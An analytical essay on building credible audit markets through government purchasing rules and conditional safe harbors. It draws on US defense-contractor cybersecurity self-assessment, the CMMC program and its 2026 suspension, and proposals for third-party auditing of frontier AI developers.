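# Can government purchasing and conditional safe harbors build a credible AI audit market?

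## What an audit market is and how governments try to create one

In an audit market, independent organizations sell examinations of other organizations, and customers, investors, insurers or courts rely on the results. The best-known example is accounting. A listed company hires an accounting firm to check its books, and shareholders, who don't see the ledgers themselves, read the auditor's opinion. Food safety, electrical goods and computer security also have audit markets. Governments can enlarge these markets by buying only from firms that meet a standard, and by giving firms that follow recognized practices some protection if they are sued. US governments have used both methods in cybersecurity for years, and both now appear in plans for auditing AI developers.

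### Why outsiders cannot see security

A customer can compare prices and try a product but cannot see whether the supplier patches its servers, who holds the administrator passwords, or whether anyone reads the logs. A clean record is weak evidence of good security, because a badly defended firm can go years without a break-in and a careful one can still be breached. Anderson and Moore, who study the economics of information security, argue that developers get no reward for strengthening their code because most users cannot tell good security from bad. If two suppliers offer identical products and only one spends heavily on defense, a buyer who cannot tell them apart takes the cheaper bid, and the careful supplier learns to stop spending. Economists call this a lemons market, after the slang for a bad used car.

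Courts face the same difficulty after a breach, when the victims sue and a judge or jury has to decide whether the firm took reasonable care. Most of the evidence is in the firm's own records, and hindsight makes any precaution it skipped look obvious. An examination done before the breach by someone with no stake in the case would help.

Publishing everything would not be a good way for a firm to show customers that it is secure, because some details, such as a network diagram, would help attackers more than customers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) argues that many of the important details about AI companies are also legitimately confidential, and that they take expertise to interpret. An auditor can examine the private material and publish only a conclusion, but readers who could not judge the firm themselves then have to decide whether to trust the auditor.

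### Who checks, and what the check attests

*ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US standards agency NIST, sorts assessments by who carries them out. In a self-assessment, a firm checks itself against a standard. In a second-party assessment, the customer checks the firm. In a third-party assessment, the assessor, or auditor, is independent of both. The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), the US Defense Department's program for verifying contractors' security, uses all three, depending on how sensitive the information is.

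The choice between them depends on risk and cost. Carnahan and Phelps (2018), in *Conformity Assessment Considerations for Federal Agencies*, advise officials to consider how often an industry has failed to meet its requirements, how much harm a failure does, and whether lawsuits or penalties already deter it. They recommend relying on the supplier's own word only when failure does little harm, penalties are adequate, or someone can pull bad products off the market. The last condition is a poor fit for failures that expose data to theft, because nobody can recall stolen data.

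Whoever checks a firm produces an attestation, a signed statement that the firm meets stated requirements. An attestation from an independent assessor is a certification. Accreditation is formal recognition that an assessor is competent and independent enough to do the work. Carnahan and Phelps explain that accreditation bodies attest to their own compliance with an international standard, and that under some arrangements staff from similar bodies review them. The top layer of any scheme therefore rests on self-declaration or peer review.

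The assessor measures conformance, meaning whether the firm meets the requirements of a framework. A framework is a published set of practices, such as NIST SP 800-171, which lists security requirements for contractors that hold sensitive government information. Conformance differs from the security outcome, which is what happens to the systems and data, including breaches, losses, insurance claims and exploitable weaknesses. Carnahan and Phelps illustrate the difference with a coffee pot. If the standard covers only the cord, a pot can pass even though its heating element is dangerous. Security standards have an additional weakness because many of their requirements concern policies and records, and a firm can write a policy without following it. Checkbox compliance means producing the documents a standard requires without the protection they are meant to show.

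### From demand to outcome

An audit can improve security only through a chain of events, and it can fail at any link.

1. Someone demands an audit. The demand may be for the certificate and not for the security behind it, in which case the cheapest route to a certificate wins.
2. The firm chooses an auditor and, usually, pays the fee. This invites audit shopping, the practice of choosing or changing auditors to get a favorable report. Brundage and colleagues cite the accounting failures at Enron and Wirecard as examples of what happens when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. There may also be too few auditors to go round, a risk that, according to GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, the Defense Department had not documented a plan to handle.
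3. The auditor examines something. It may be the wrong thing (documents instead of systems, or one product out of ten), and the findings age. For AI systems, which change constantly, Brundage and colleagues reckon that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks.
4. The auditor issues a report. A bare pass conceals how narrow the examination was. Accountants have long struggled with an "expectations gap": the public believes that an audit rules out fraud, while auditors claim much less.
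5. The report has consequences. A firm wins or loses a contract, a premium, a lawsuit. If every firm passes, or if the buyer waives the requirement whenever it becomes inconvenient, the report changes nothing.
6. Security improves, or it does not. Even an honest audit with real consequences achieves little if the framework lists the wrong precautions, and money for paperwork can come out of the budget for defense.

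### Two levers

A government can use its purchasing power by writing a requirement into its contracts, so that firms that do not meet it cannot win the business. This can reach many firms without a law covering the whole economy. According to GAO, roughly 200,000 companies supply the Defense Department. Contract requirements do not affect firms that never sell to the government, however. They are also less effective when an agency badly needs a product and has only one plausible supplier, because the agency then has a strong reason to accept thin evidence of compliance.

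The other tool is a conditional safe harbor, a law that reduces a firm's liability or legal duties if it meets a stated condition, such as conformance with a framework. An attestation has no such effect on its own. Gaia-X's *Attestation*, a glossary entry from a European data-infrastructure project, reproduces the current international definition, which includes a note that the assurance does not by itself provide "contractual or other legal guarantees". A legislature has to add the legal force, and it can choose how much. Some US states offer firms that follow a security framework an affirmative defense, which defeats or limits a claim if the defendant raises and proves it. Under a rebuttable presumption, which is more generous, the court assumes the firm took reasonable care until the plaintiff shows otherwise, while outright immunity ends the claim.

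Suppliers bear the cost of a purchasing rule and pass some of it to the government in their prices. Under a safe harbor, people injured by a breach or an accident lose part of their legal claim. A safe harbor therefore makes sense only if the audits prevent more harm than the threat of lawsuits would have, so it needs credible audits even more than a purchasing rule does.

### Three tests of credibility

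A credible audit market passes three tests.

Audit reports must differ between good and bad firms. Suppose half the firms in a market have good defenses. If an auditor passes 95 percent of those firms and 90 percent of the rest, a buyer learns almost nothing from a pass, because it raises the probability that a firm is well defended from 50 percent to only 51 percent. If the auditor passes only 20 percent of the badly defended firms, a pass raises that probability to 83 percent. A high pass rate doesn't prove that an auditor is lax, since weak firms may fix their problems before the audit or avoid being audited altogether. But if no firm ever fails, buyers can't tell whether the auditors are lax.

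Auditors must face penalties for bad reports, because a lenient auditor keeps the client and next year's fee. Leniency is profitable unless that gain is smaller than the penalty for a false or careless report multiplied by the chance that someone discovers it. The penalty might be a lawsuit, lost accreditation or a ruined reputation. The chance of discovery depends largely on back-checks, in which someone else re-examines a sample of audited sites. Even a severe penalty deters little without them.

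A favorable audit report must predict fewer failures. Anderson and Moore point to evaluation schemes run so poorly that a buyer would get better security by picking a product at random than by choosing an approved one. This can happen when vendors with something to hide are the keenest to get a seal of approval. If careful firms are the ones that volunteer for audits, however, their certificates will predict fewer breaches even if the audits changed nothing. That is enough for a buyer choosing a supplier, but a government hoping to raise security across an industry needs evidence that the audit itself made firms safer.

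### The same idea for AI

Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems, mostly decide which outsiders test those systems and on what terms. Brundage and colleagues report that, as of December 2025, participation was voluntary and most evaluators had only the access of an ordinary user. Those with more access worked under confidential contracts that let the developer influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. Evaluators depended on the companies' goodwill for access and sometimes for money. The paper proposes frontier AI audits, in which third parties use non-public information to verify a leading developer's safety and security claims and practices. Governments are considering using their own purchasing and conditional safe harbors to create demand for these audits. Brundage and colleagues favor using government purchasing. They also want safe harbors,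 but for auditors and good-faith safety researchers, and they warn against creating a liability gap.

The proposal for a market of licensed private overseers is older. Gillian Hadfield, now at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, set it out in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), a preprint they finished in December 2019. In the fuller version, *Regulatory Markets* (2023), they argue that governments lack the technical skill to write detailed rules for AI, and that the industry bodies that could write them aren't accountable to voters. They propose that government set the outcome, such as a ceiling on the accident rate of self-driving cars, and license several private regulators that can show their methods achieve it. Every firm in the sector would then have to buy oversight from one of them. Firms could choose among regulators on cost and efficiency,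 but a regulator that missed the government's outcome would risk losing its license, which is supposed to keep competition from eroding quality.

Hadfield and Clark describe three ways this could go wrong. A private regulator that sells its services to AI companies may help them cheat. Two or three developers are too few customers to keep several regulators in business, which is a problem for frontier AI. The government may also neglect its own role. As warnings, they cite the credit rating agencies, which before the 2008 financial crisis had legal protection against liability for their errors and no formal government oversight, and the underfunded supervision of Boeing before the 737 MAX crashes.

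Dean Ball, a policy analyst who later advised the White House on AI, introduced legal protection as an incentive. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) names Hadfield and Clark's paper as one of his largest inspirations but replaces their mandatory system with a voluntary one. A government commission licenses private bodies, each of which publishes safety and security standards and audits the developers that opt in once a year. In return, a developer gets a safe harbor from tort liability (civil claims for injury or loss) when users misuse its models to harm others. It loses this protection if its conduct is reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, and the protection does not cover harms from its own use of its models. Ball argues that AI resembles electricity or the telephone network, whose providers seldom answer for what customers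 do with the service. He also argues that without the safe harbor, judges and juries with no particular expertise would write the first real standards for AI.

Ball also tries to discourage audit shopping. If the commission finds that a private body has been negligent, it can revoke the body's license, and every developer under that body immediately loses protection. Careful firms therefore have a reason to avoid a lax certifier. Ball calls this a blunt instrument and intends it only for serious misconduct. It may be too blunt, because there are so few frontier developers that one revocation could strip protection from much of the industry, including firms that had done nothing wrong. A commission might well be reluctant to use it.

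Making the scheme voluntary also changes where demand comes from. The law creates it under Hadfield and Clark's earlier plan, while under Ball's it depends on how much developers fear being sued. Ball accepts that a weaker protection, such as a rebuttable presumption, might lead some of them to stay out. Hadfield and Clark also make measured outcomes a condition of the license, whereas Ball leaves the standards to the private bodies and suggests that lawmakers could add outcome targets once there is more data on harms.

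Fathom, a nonprofit where Ball was a fellow, took the idea to state legislatures. In October 2025, Axios' *Bill spotlight* reported that Fathom's first attempt in California, SB 813, had stalled and that Fathom expected a revised version, with a different form of legal protection, the following year. Fathom also expected two similar bills in other states, with more to follow.

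## Purchasing rules that accept the seller's own word

Under the cheapest purchasing rule, suppliers check their own compliance and sign a statement. The US Defense Department has relied on this method since the end of 2017 to protect much of the sensitive data its contractors hold, and federal agencies later asked their software suppliers for similar statements. Government auditors and assessors eventually visited some of the defense contractors and checked whether their networks matched what they had signed.

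### How a defense contractor scores itself

A clause in defense contracts, DFARS 252.204-7012, applies to firms that hold controlled unclassified information, such as technical data that is sensitive but not classified. These firms must report cyber incidents to the Department of Defense within 72 hours and meet at least the 110 requirements of NIST SP 800-171. They must also require the same of subcontractors that handle the information. The department gave firms until December 31, 2017 to comply.

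At first, a firm promised to comply simply by bidding. It also had to keep a system security plan, which described its network and how it met each requirement, and a plan of action for any requirements it had not yet met. A firm with gaps could satisfy the clause if it had a dated plan for closing them. In slides from the department's own assessment center, *Defense Industrial Base Controlled Unclassified Information Protection and Cybersecurity Assessment Lessons Learned*, Mason and Salmon (2020) classed such a firm as compliant and described the assessment as "Not a Pass / Fail".

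In an interim rule that September, the Department of Defense (2020) turned the promise into a numerical score. Under the department's *NIST SP 800-171 DoD Assessment Methodology, Version 1.2.1* (2020), a firm starts at 110 and loses 5 points for each unmet requirement that could lead to serious exploitation of the network or theft of data, 3 points for each with a confined effect, and 1 point for each of the rest. Only two requirements, encryption and multifactor login (a second proof of identity besides the password), earn partial credit. A firm can lose 5 points on each of 44 requirements, so the lowest possible score is minus 203.

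*Defense Industrial Base Cybersecurity Assessment Center (DIBCAC)* (Henderson and Spence, 2022), a later presentation from the same center, lists the ten requirements most often unmet. Suppose a firm fails exactly those ten. It has a plan of action for each gap, uses multifactor login only for administrators and remote staff, and encrypts its data with software that lacks the required federal validation.

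| Unmet requirement | Points lost |
|---|---|
| Validated encryption (encryption in use, but not validated) | 3 |
| Multifactor login (administrators and remote staff only) | 3 |
| Finding and correcting system flaws | 5 |
| Assessing risk periodically | 3 |
| Scanning for vulnerabilities | 5 |
| Reviewing which events the system logs | 1 |
| Alerts when logging fails | 1 |
| Reviewing and analyzing the logs | 5 |
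| Testing the response to an incident | 1 |
| Keeping a baseline configuration | 5 |
| **Total** | **32** |

The firm scores 78, the same as a firm with 32 gaps of the least serious kind, and a buyer who sees only the total cannot tell them apart. Under the 2020 rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2022), a contractor could file by email. It sent the total, the date, the name of the person who did the assessment and a few details identifying the system, but no supporting evidence.

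The firm also has some discretion over what counts as a gap. It can score a "temporary deficiency" as met if a plan of action covers it, and the department sets no standard time limit for "temporary." Two honest people could therefore score the same network differently.

The score goes into a government database, the Supplier Performance Risk System, where contracting officials can look it up. The department rates its confidence in these scores as "Low" because the firms generate them. It raises the rating to "Medium" if government staff review the firm's security plan, and to "High" only if the firm demonstrates its controls in an examination.

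The CMMC program now lets some firms assess themselves. Under a contract rule in the Federal Register (2025), firms file their results and an "affirming official" vouches for continuing compliance. According to GAO, firms at the program's middle level that may assess themselves do so every three years and affirm compliance every year. A July memo from the Department of War (2026), formerly the Defense Department, lets buyers keep asking for self-assessments while the planned move to outside assessors is suspended.

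### What auditors found in 2019

In June 2018 the Secretary of Defense asked the department's Inspector General to check whether contractors were protecting controlled unclassified information. The DoD Inspector General's *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information on Contractor-Owned Networks* (2019) reports the results. The auditors began with 12,075 contractors that had active contracts worth $1 million or more. They asked contracting offices which contracts put controlled information on the contractors' own networks, shuffled the answers, and took the first contractor listed for each part of the department.

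Of the 26 firms in the sample, 17 had expired contracts, held no controlled information, or held it only on government equipment. The department's information about who held its data was therefore wrong or out of date for about two-thirds of the sample. The auditors assessed the other nine firms and added one from an earlier audit. One of the ten worked on government equipment, which left nine contractor networks to test.

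All nine firms had deficiencies. Eight had inadequate rules for locking accounts after inactivity or failed logins, and seven allowed weak passwords. Six were slow to fix known vulnerabilities, and six did not protect information on removable media such as USB sticks. Three failed to generate and review reports of system activity, and three gave users access that their duties did not justify. The auditors' summary lists seven firms without full multifactor login, but according to their detailed account, two firms did not use it for their networks and the other seven had not extended it to every workstation.

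Some of these counts probably overstate how far the firms broke their contracts. The auditors wanted 15-character passwords and a lockout after 15 minutes of inactivity or three failed logins. The department's chief information office refused to impose those limits, arguing that federal rules on controlled information prohibited it. The auditors acknowledged that one firm, which locked accounts after 20 minutes or five failed attempts, met the NIST requirement. The finding on multifactor login is firmer, because the NIST standard plainly requires it. Two firms lacked multifactor login, and a system administrator at one of them told the auditors that the requirement was a financial hardship for small businesses, although the firm had accepted a contract that included it.

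Nine firms, chosen roughly one per agency, are not enough to estimate the failure rate among 12,075. But full compliance was probably uncommon, because if half of all contractors had been fully compliant, every firm in a random sample of eight or nine would fail less than once in 200 tries. Commercial data from about the same time also suggest that full compliance was uncommon. Cybersecurity Ventures' *Reality Check* described a private assessor's clients, all of whom knew about the clause and wanted to comply. None met every requirement, and on average they had 39 percent of the controls in place. However, an assessor's clients may be firms that already know they need help.

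The auditors also faulted contracting offices, which had no process for verifying a firm's security before awarding a contract and did not always know which contracts involved controlled information. When the auditors recommended that the Air Force check that its contractor had fixed its problems, an Air Force official replied that contracting officers were not cybersecurity experts. Three years later, the DoD Inspector General's *Audit of the Protection of Military Research Information and Technologies* (2022) found similar weaknesses at academic and research contractors. Five did not use automated controls to restrict removable media, and four did not disable accounts after long periods of inactivity. The Inspector General again blamed contracting officers for not verifying compliance.

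### Whether the scores hold up

The 2019 audit tested a general promise, because contractors did not yet have to file scores. The department's assessment center was responsible for checking the scores themselves. Mason and Salmon reported that by mid-June 2020 the center had finished 16 pilot assessments and 53 of the 110 it planned for that fiscal year. Incomplete multifactor login and unvalidated encryption topped their list of common findings. The same two problems topped Henderson and Spence's list in October 2022, almost two years after contractors had to start filing scores.

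The center planned to compare each firm's own score with the assessors' final one. Henderson and Spence's slides compare the average original entry with the average updated entry, but averages cannot show how many firms overstated their scores. A score can also change because the firm fixed something or had made an honest mistake.

Individual cases show how large the error can be. Summit 7's *A Perfect SPRS Score Turned Into a $507K Settlement* describes a False Claims Act case in which a contractor reported a perfect 110 and government assessors scored it at minus 170. On this 313-point scale, a score that low means the firm had failed nearly every requirement that mattered. DTC Inc.'s *Your SPRS Score Is a First Impression* (2026) reports that another contractor, MORSE Corp, claimed 104 when its actual score was minus 142. Such cases become public because the gap is so large, so they don't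 show how common smaller exaggerations are.

Many firms do report bad scores. Merrill Research surveys contractors for CyberSheath, a company that sells compliance services. MeriTalk reports that the average self-reported score in these surveys was minus 25 in 2022, minus 15 in 2023 and minus 12 in 2024. A firm willing to lie would be unlikely to report a negative score. *CMMC's paradox* (Washington Technology, 2026) reports that the average then jumped to plus 33 in 2025 and plus 51 in 2026. Meanwhile, the share of firms expressing high confidence in their scores fell from 94 percent in 2024 to 89 percent in 2025 and 65 percent in 2026, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

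Security may have improved that much as CMMC approached, or firms may have scored themselves more generously once a low score could lose them work. The fall in confidence fits the second explanation, but it would also fit firms learning how much evidence an assessor would want. The survey cannot establish which explanation is right, because nobody checked the scores and only 67 percent of respondents had filed one.

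### The software attestation form

Software suppliers gave the government even less to check. After a May 2021 executive order on cybersecurity, NIST published its Secure Software Development Framework, a set of practices for writing software safely. Davis Wright Tremaine's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Requirements, Directs Agency-Led and Risk-Based Approach* (2026) describes what followed. In 2022 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, told agencies in memo M-22-18 to obtain attestations from their software suppliers. OMB issued a second memo, M-23-16, in 2023, and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, created a common form and a central repository.

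A company that signed the form attested that it followed practices drawn from the NIST framework, such as building software in secured environments, tracking where components came from and checking code for vulnerabilities. It did not certify that a particular product was free of flaws. The signature was the main evidence, and a supplier did not have to attach proof to the form. An agency could ask for more, such as a software bill of materials, which lists a program's components.

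OMB withdrew the requirement on January 23, 2026, in memo M-26-05, *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*. OMB director Vought (2026) wrote in the memo that the policy had imposed "unproven and burdensome software accounting processes that prioritized compliance over genuine security investments". He added that it had diverted agencies from developing requirements suited to their own needs and had neglected insecure hardware. The memo rescinded both earlier memos, though agencies may still use the form. The administration had already dropped a plan to make collecting the forms part of the federal purchasing rules, according to Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* (2026).

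"Unproven" is a fair description of the scheme. It had no assessors like the Defense Department's, so it produced no figures on how many signed forms were true or whether the products became safer. But Vought offered no figures on the burden either. The point about hardware supports adding a hardware requirement and does not count against the software one.

In *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation*, Lipner replied for SAFECode, a software security industry group that he directs. He wrote that SAFECode had not found the attestation especially burdensome, because any organization with a mature security program would almost certainly meet the NIST framework and produce the supporting records through its normal work. His main complaint was that the form covered only some of the framework's practices.

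If Lipner is right, the form put little burden on good firms and changed little about their practices. Any security gain had to come from weaker suppliers that improved their practices before signing, or that declined to sign and lost the business. A weak supplier could also sign falsely, with no penalty unless somebody checked.

Under the new policy, each agency is supposed to validate its suppliers' security based on its own risk assessment. That could be stricter than collecting forms, but it relies on agencies to do work that the Inspector General found defense contracting offices were not doing. Suppliers may also face different demands from each agency, and Morrison Foerster's *OMB Relaxes Federal Contractor Software Attestation Requirements* (2026) predicts that this will create more uncertainty for them.

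### What a signature is worth

Cost is the best argument for self-assessment. GAO reports that the Defense Department estimates a CMMC assessment will cost between $4,042 and $117,768, depending on the type. Industry objected particularly to the price of outside assessments. Roughly three-quarters of the department's suppliers are small businesses, and some could stop selling to it if they had to pay an amount near the top of that range.

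Self-assessment can also reach every firm at once. The department counted about 29,500 firms a year that received awards containing the clause in fiscal years 2021 to 2023. The government's center planned 110 assessments for 2020, and at that rate it would need more than 260 years to assess each of those firms once. Assessors use self-assessments too, since their most thorough examination begins with the firm's self-assessment.

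The signature also makes a false score easier to prosecute, because prosecutors can compare a specific statement with the facts instead of arguing over whether the firm's security was "adequate". Jenner & Block's *Department of War Suspends CMMC Phase II* (2026) warns contractors that inaccurate self-assessments still expose them to False Claims Act liability while outside assessments are on hold. That threat deters firms only if they think someone might check their scores. One firm in the 2019 audit set up multifactor login only during the audit, which began more than five months after the deadline for meeting the requirement.

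The defense record supports using self-scores to decide which firms to inspect first, but not treating a high score as proof of conformance. Some firms' scores were off by more than 200 points, and nobody has established how many others were off by less.

Even an accurate score may be a poor guide to security. The department weighted the requirements by its judgment of how much harm each gap could do, and its scoring document cites no breach data to support the weights. Conformance and protection can also diverge. Under the encryption requirement, for example, a firm loses 3 points for using a sound encryption method in software that has not passed federal testing, and installing a patch can invalidate the approval of software that has passed.

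One way to test the scores would be to compare them with incident reports. Between March 2015 and June 2018, 126 contractors reported 248 security incidents to the department, but the Inspector General's auditors did not compare those reports with how well the firms met the requirements. Such a comparison could mislead, because a firm has to notice a break-in before it can report one. Three of the nine firms in the 2019 audit were not properly reviewing their systems for unusual activity, and firms like that could look safer than firms that do.

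## Purchasing rules that require an outside assessor

After the Inspector General's 2019 audit, the Defense Department decided to stop relying on contractors' own statements. Its new program, the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), would require many contractors to hire an outside assessor and pass the assessment before they could win work. No industry of licensed assessors existed, so the department had to help create one. Getting the requirement into contracts took five years. The department suspended outside assessment in July 2026, four months before it was to become a general condition of award.

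### The design of CMMC

The program has three levels, which depend on how sensitive the contractor's information is.

| Level | Information the firm handles | Requirements | Who examines the firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Federal contract information, meaning non-public details of a contract | 15 | The firm itself, every year |
| 2 | Controlled unclassified information | 110 | An outside assessor if the information is defense-related, otherwise the firm itself, every three years |
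| 3 | Controlled information tied to critical programs | 134 | The department's own assessment center, every three years |

Firms at every level also affirm each year that they still comply. According to GAO, the office that needs the product chooses the level, the contracting officer writes it into the solicitation, and a bidder must hold that status when the department awards the contract.

The audit market is the part of Level 2 that requires an outside assessor. A nonprofit, The Cyber AB, is the program's only accreditation body. It authorizes assessor firms, enforces a code of conduct, and decides appeals when a contractor disputes a result. The department signed an agreement with it in March 2020 and a contract that November, under which the department pays it nothing. Before an assessor firm can start work, it must pass a Level 2 examination of its own network by the department's assessment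 center. A separate organization trains and certifies the individual assessors. A subsidiary of The Cyber AB did this until December 2025, when ISACA, a professional association, began taking over.

A contractor finds an assessor firm in an online marketplace, agrees on a price and hires it. The Cyber AB (2026), in its reply to a call for comments on the program, stressed that the contractor fills out no government form and needs no official's approval. At least three certified assessors work on each examination, checking 320 detailed objectives under the 110 requirements. If the contractor passes, the assessor firm itself issues the certificate and uploads the results to a department database.

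A certificate lasts three years, but a contractor that significantly changes its network must pay for another complete assessment. The Cyber AB warned that this discourages firms from modernizing their systems or adding security. A firm may wait until its certificate expires to replace an old server. CMMC also still tests firms against the second revision of NIST SP 800-171, although NIST issued a third in May 2024. Accreditation officials told GAO that updating the training and exams could take up to a year once new rules were final.

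### What a certificate costs

An assessment at the top of the department's estimated range costs $117,768, or about $39,000 a year over the three-year life of a certificate. That is negligible for a firm with $100 million in annual defense sales, but almost 4 percent of revenue for a firm with $1 million. The smaller firm also has to spend the money before it knows whether it will win the contract.

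Preparing for the assessment can cost more than the assessment. The Cyber AB, which had to meet the same 110 requirements, listed its main burdens as an outside company to run its IT and security, Microsoft's high-security government cloud, a large set of documents, a practice assessment and ongoing compliance work. The published letter omits the amounts. Only the practice assessment and some of the documents exist purely because of the audit. The rest is mostly the cost of protecting the data. A firm that had never met the requirements could therefore see CMMC as a huge new expense, although much of the bill was for security it had already promised.

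The Cyber AB also said it did some of its own compliance exercises "solely to satisfy assessment expectations", including risk assessments written to match the wording of the controls and the keywords assessors looked for. It judged that this paperwork reduced risk the least for the effort involved. It most valued multifactor login, limits on users' access, monitoring logs and patching software promptly. This is one small organization's opinion, offered without measurements, but its criticism carries some weight because it has strong reason to defend the program.

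### From launch to contracts

Congress called for a comprehensive cybersecurity framework for defense contractors in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2020, and the Defense Department launched CMMC that year. Companies objected to its price, its complexity and the number of requirements, and in November 2021 the department announced a simpler version. It published a proposed program rule in December 2023 and a final one in October 2024, which took effect on December 16, 2024, according to the Federal Register. A second rule, which put CMMC into contracts, took effect on November 10, 2025.

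The contract rule began a 36-month rollout. Phase I relied mainly on self-assessments. Phase II, due on November 10, 2026, would have brought in outside assessment for contractors handling defense-related controlled information.

Assessor firms therefore had to invest years before anybody had to hire them. They also depended on continued political support, which looked solid in early 2025. Federal News Network's *DoD shepherds CMMC through Trump deregulatory initiative* (2025) quoted Bostjanick, a CMMC official, who expected the new administration to back the program because adversaries had stolen the designs of the F-35 and F-22 fighters. Katie Arrington, one of CMMC's architects, had just returned to the Pentagon as acting chief information officer. Kirsten Davies, who held that job by the summer of 2026, announced the suspension. Arrington, by then outside government, argued in *CMMC Works.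 Now let's sharpen it* (2026) that this was the wrong time to loosen the standard.

The Cyber AB reported in August 2026 that about 2,000 contractors had earned Level 2 certificates from outside assessors since early 2025, ahead of the deadline. That is about 7 percent of the roughly 29,500 firms a year that receive awards containing the department's cybersecurity clause. The comparison is rough because some of those firms hold no controlled information on their own networks, while subcontractors also need certificates. The department estimated in its 2024 program rule that about 76,600 firms would eventually need an outside assessment, and the certificates issued so far equal less than 3 percent of that number.

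### Whether there were too few assessors

Defense officials told GAO they had no documented plan for a shortage of assessors because the supply was outside their control and they had not known they needed to document such risks. They planned to rely on waivers, which senior acquisition officials could approve when the requirement threatened competition or delayed an important capability.

GAO pointed out that waivers do not increase the supply of assessors. Under department policy, waivers were also inappropriate for work that requires a contractor cleared to handle classified information, so subcontractors on those jobs would still need certificates even if they could not find an assessor. If the department often waived the requirement, firms that had paid for certificates would gain little from them. The department accepted GAO's recommendation to plan for these risks.

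Estimates of the shortage conflict, partly because people count different things. *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (Host, 2026) reported that experts thought the department needed thousands of third-party assessors, not around 100, to cut waiting times and fees. But the figure of around 100 counted firms, and each firm employs or contracts with several assessors. The Cyber AB forecast enough capacity by the end of 2028, when it expected the rollout to finish. The Cyber AB has an interest in that forecast, and assessors have an interest in a busy market.

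The supply was growing quickly.

| | December 2025 (GAO) | August 2026 (The Cyber AB) |
|---|---|---|
| Authorized assessor firms | 92 | over 110 |
| Certified assessors | 633 | over 1,100 |
| Certified professionals, who assist them | 1,339 | over 2,000 |

Whether there are enough assessors depends on how many firms need certificates. As a rough estimate, 1,100 assessors in teams of three make about 365 teams, which could complete about 8,800 assessments a year at two a month each. If 29,500 firms need a certificate every three years, the market has to supply about 9,800 assessments a year, slightly more than these teams could manage. If 76,600 firms need one, it has to supply about 25,500, nearly three times what the teams could manage. Two a month is a generous assumption because some certified assessors work part-time or do other jobs.

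The record so far doesn't show whether there are enough assessors. They issued two thousand certificates in roughly a year and a half, only one or two a month for each assessor firm, but most contractors weren't yet required to buy one. The phased rollout would also have spread demand over several years, since a contractor needs a certificate only when it competes for a contract that requires one. A shortage was likely if the higher estimate was right and contractors rushed to beat the November deadline, though supply might have caught up by 2028.

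The department could have loosened some constraints itself. Assessors must pass a government background investigation that takes several months, even though contractors' own staff handle the same information without one. The Cyber AB proposed replacing the investigation with a commercial background check and cutting the minimum team from three certified assessors to two. On the assumptions above, smaller teams would raise capacity to about 13,200 assessments a year, enough to meet the lower estimate of demand but only half of the higher one.

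The purchasing staff were not ready either. CMMC officials wanted 70 percent of the relevant staff to take new training within a year of the program's start, which meant about 113,000 people for the introductory course. By September 2025, two months before the contract rule took effect, 267 had finished it. These staff choose the CMMC level for each contract. Setting it too high creates demand for assessments that protect nothing important, and setting it too low leaves sensitive data unchecked.

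### Why the department suspended the requirement

On July 13, 2026, the department suspended Phase II and all later stages. Its announcement, the Department of War's *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026), blamed "prohibitive compliance costs and bureaucratic burdens". It cited Small Business Administration reports as confirmation that CMMC was driving innovative companies out of defense work, but did not say how many had left or what they had paid. SC Media's *Pentagon suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements* (2026) mentioned an estimate that compliance would cost small businesses more than $7 billion. Stanciuc's *Pentagon pauses the cyber audit rule that was pushing small suppliers out* (2026) listed a shortage of assessors among the reasons for the suspension, but the department's announcement does not mention one.

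The argument from cost doesn't separate the price of an assessment from the price of the security being assessed. The department kept all 110 requirements in force and suspended only the outside check. A firm that complies therefore saves the assessor's fee and the cost of preparing for the visit, but still pays for its defenses. A firm saves much more only if it skips the defenses because no assessor will check them. If most of the $7 billion is the cost of implementing the requirements, the suspension will save honest firms little of it.

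High costs could still be a good reason to change the program, since suppliers may leave and the military may have no substitute for their products. If some requirements are not worth their cost, the department should cut those requirements and keep the outside assessment. Cutting them would also help firms that were already complying, while removing the assessment would mainly help firms that were not.

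For now, the department enforces the standard through self-assessments and selected government examinations. Troutman Pepper Locke (2026), a law firm, told clients to expect contracting offices to remove demands for outside certification even from existing solicitations and contracts. Firms that had hurried to get certified lost the competitive advantage they had paid for. DefenseScoop reported that the official reply to a question about this money was that "every dollar spent on security is a wise dollar spent". That reply applies better to money spent on improving defenses than to assessors' fees.

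### The replies and the review

The department gave a task force 60 days to review the program and asked industry for comments by August 14. Davies said the group included leaders from several parts of the department, the SBA and the White House, but would not name its members, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon task force to review CMMC hits the ground running* (2026). Davies promised to publish the group's report. The SBA Office of Advocacy told small businesses that the task force would use the comments to "definitively reduce compliance and cost burdens", so the direction of reform was largely fixed before the comments came in.

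More than 1,100 replies arrived, with over 10,000 pages of documents. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*, reported that Davies said more than half of the respondents favored the pause and "some level of reform". That figure combines support for the pause with support for reform. The Cyber AB also wants reform but strongly defends outside assessment, so support for reform doesn't show how many contractors want to abolish outside assessment. Respondents also chose whether to reply, and firms facing a large bill had more reason to write than firms that had already paid it.

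The Cyber AB argued that the department can verify compliance in only three ways: self-assessment, inspection by its own staff and outside certification. It considers self-assessment a proven failure and government inspection impossible at the necessary scale. It also admitted that its own self-assessments had been less rigorous than the practice and official assessments that followed. It said this was because the people who score a firm's security are often responsible for it and have to report the gaps to their bosses. This plausibly explains how a score can be wrong without deliberate fraud.

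The Cyber AB also points, less persuasively, to the assessor firms themselves. About 80 percent are small businesses, and it says they have met the same requirements largely without complaint. But these firms chose to enter the cybersecurity business and sell that expertise, unlike a machine shop with 20 employees. The Cyber AB also acknowledges that even some would-be assessors failed.

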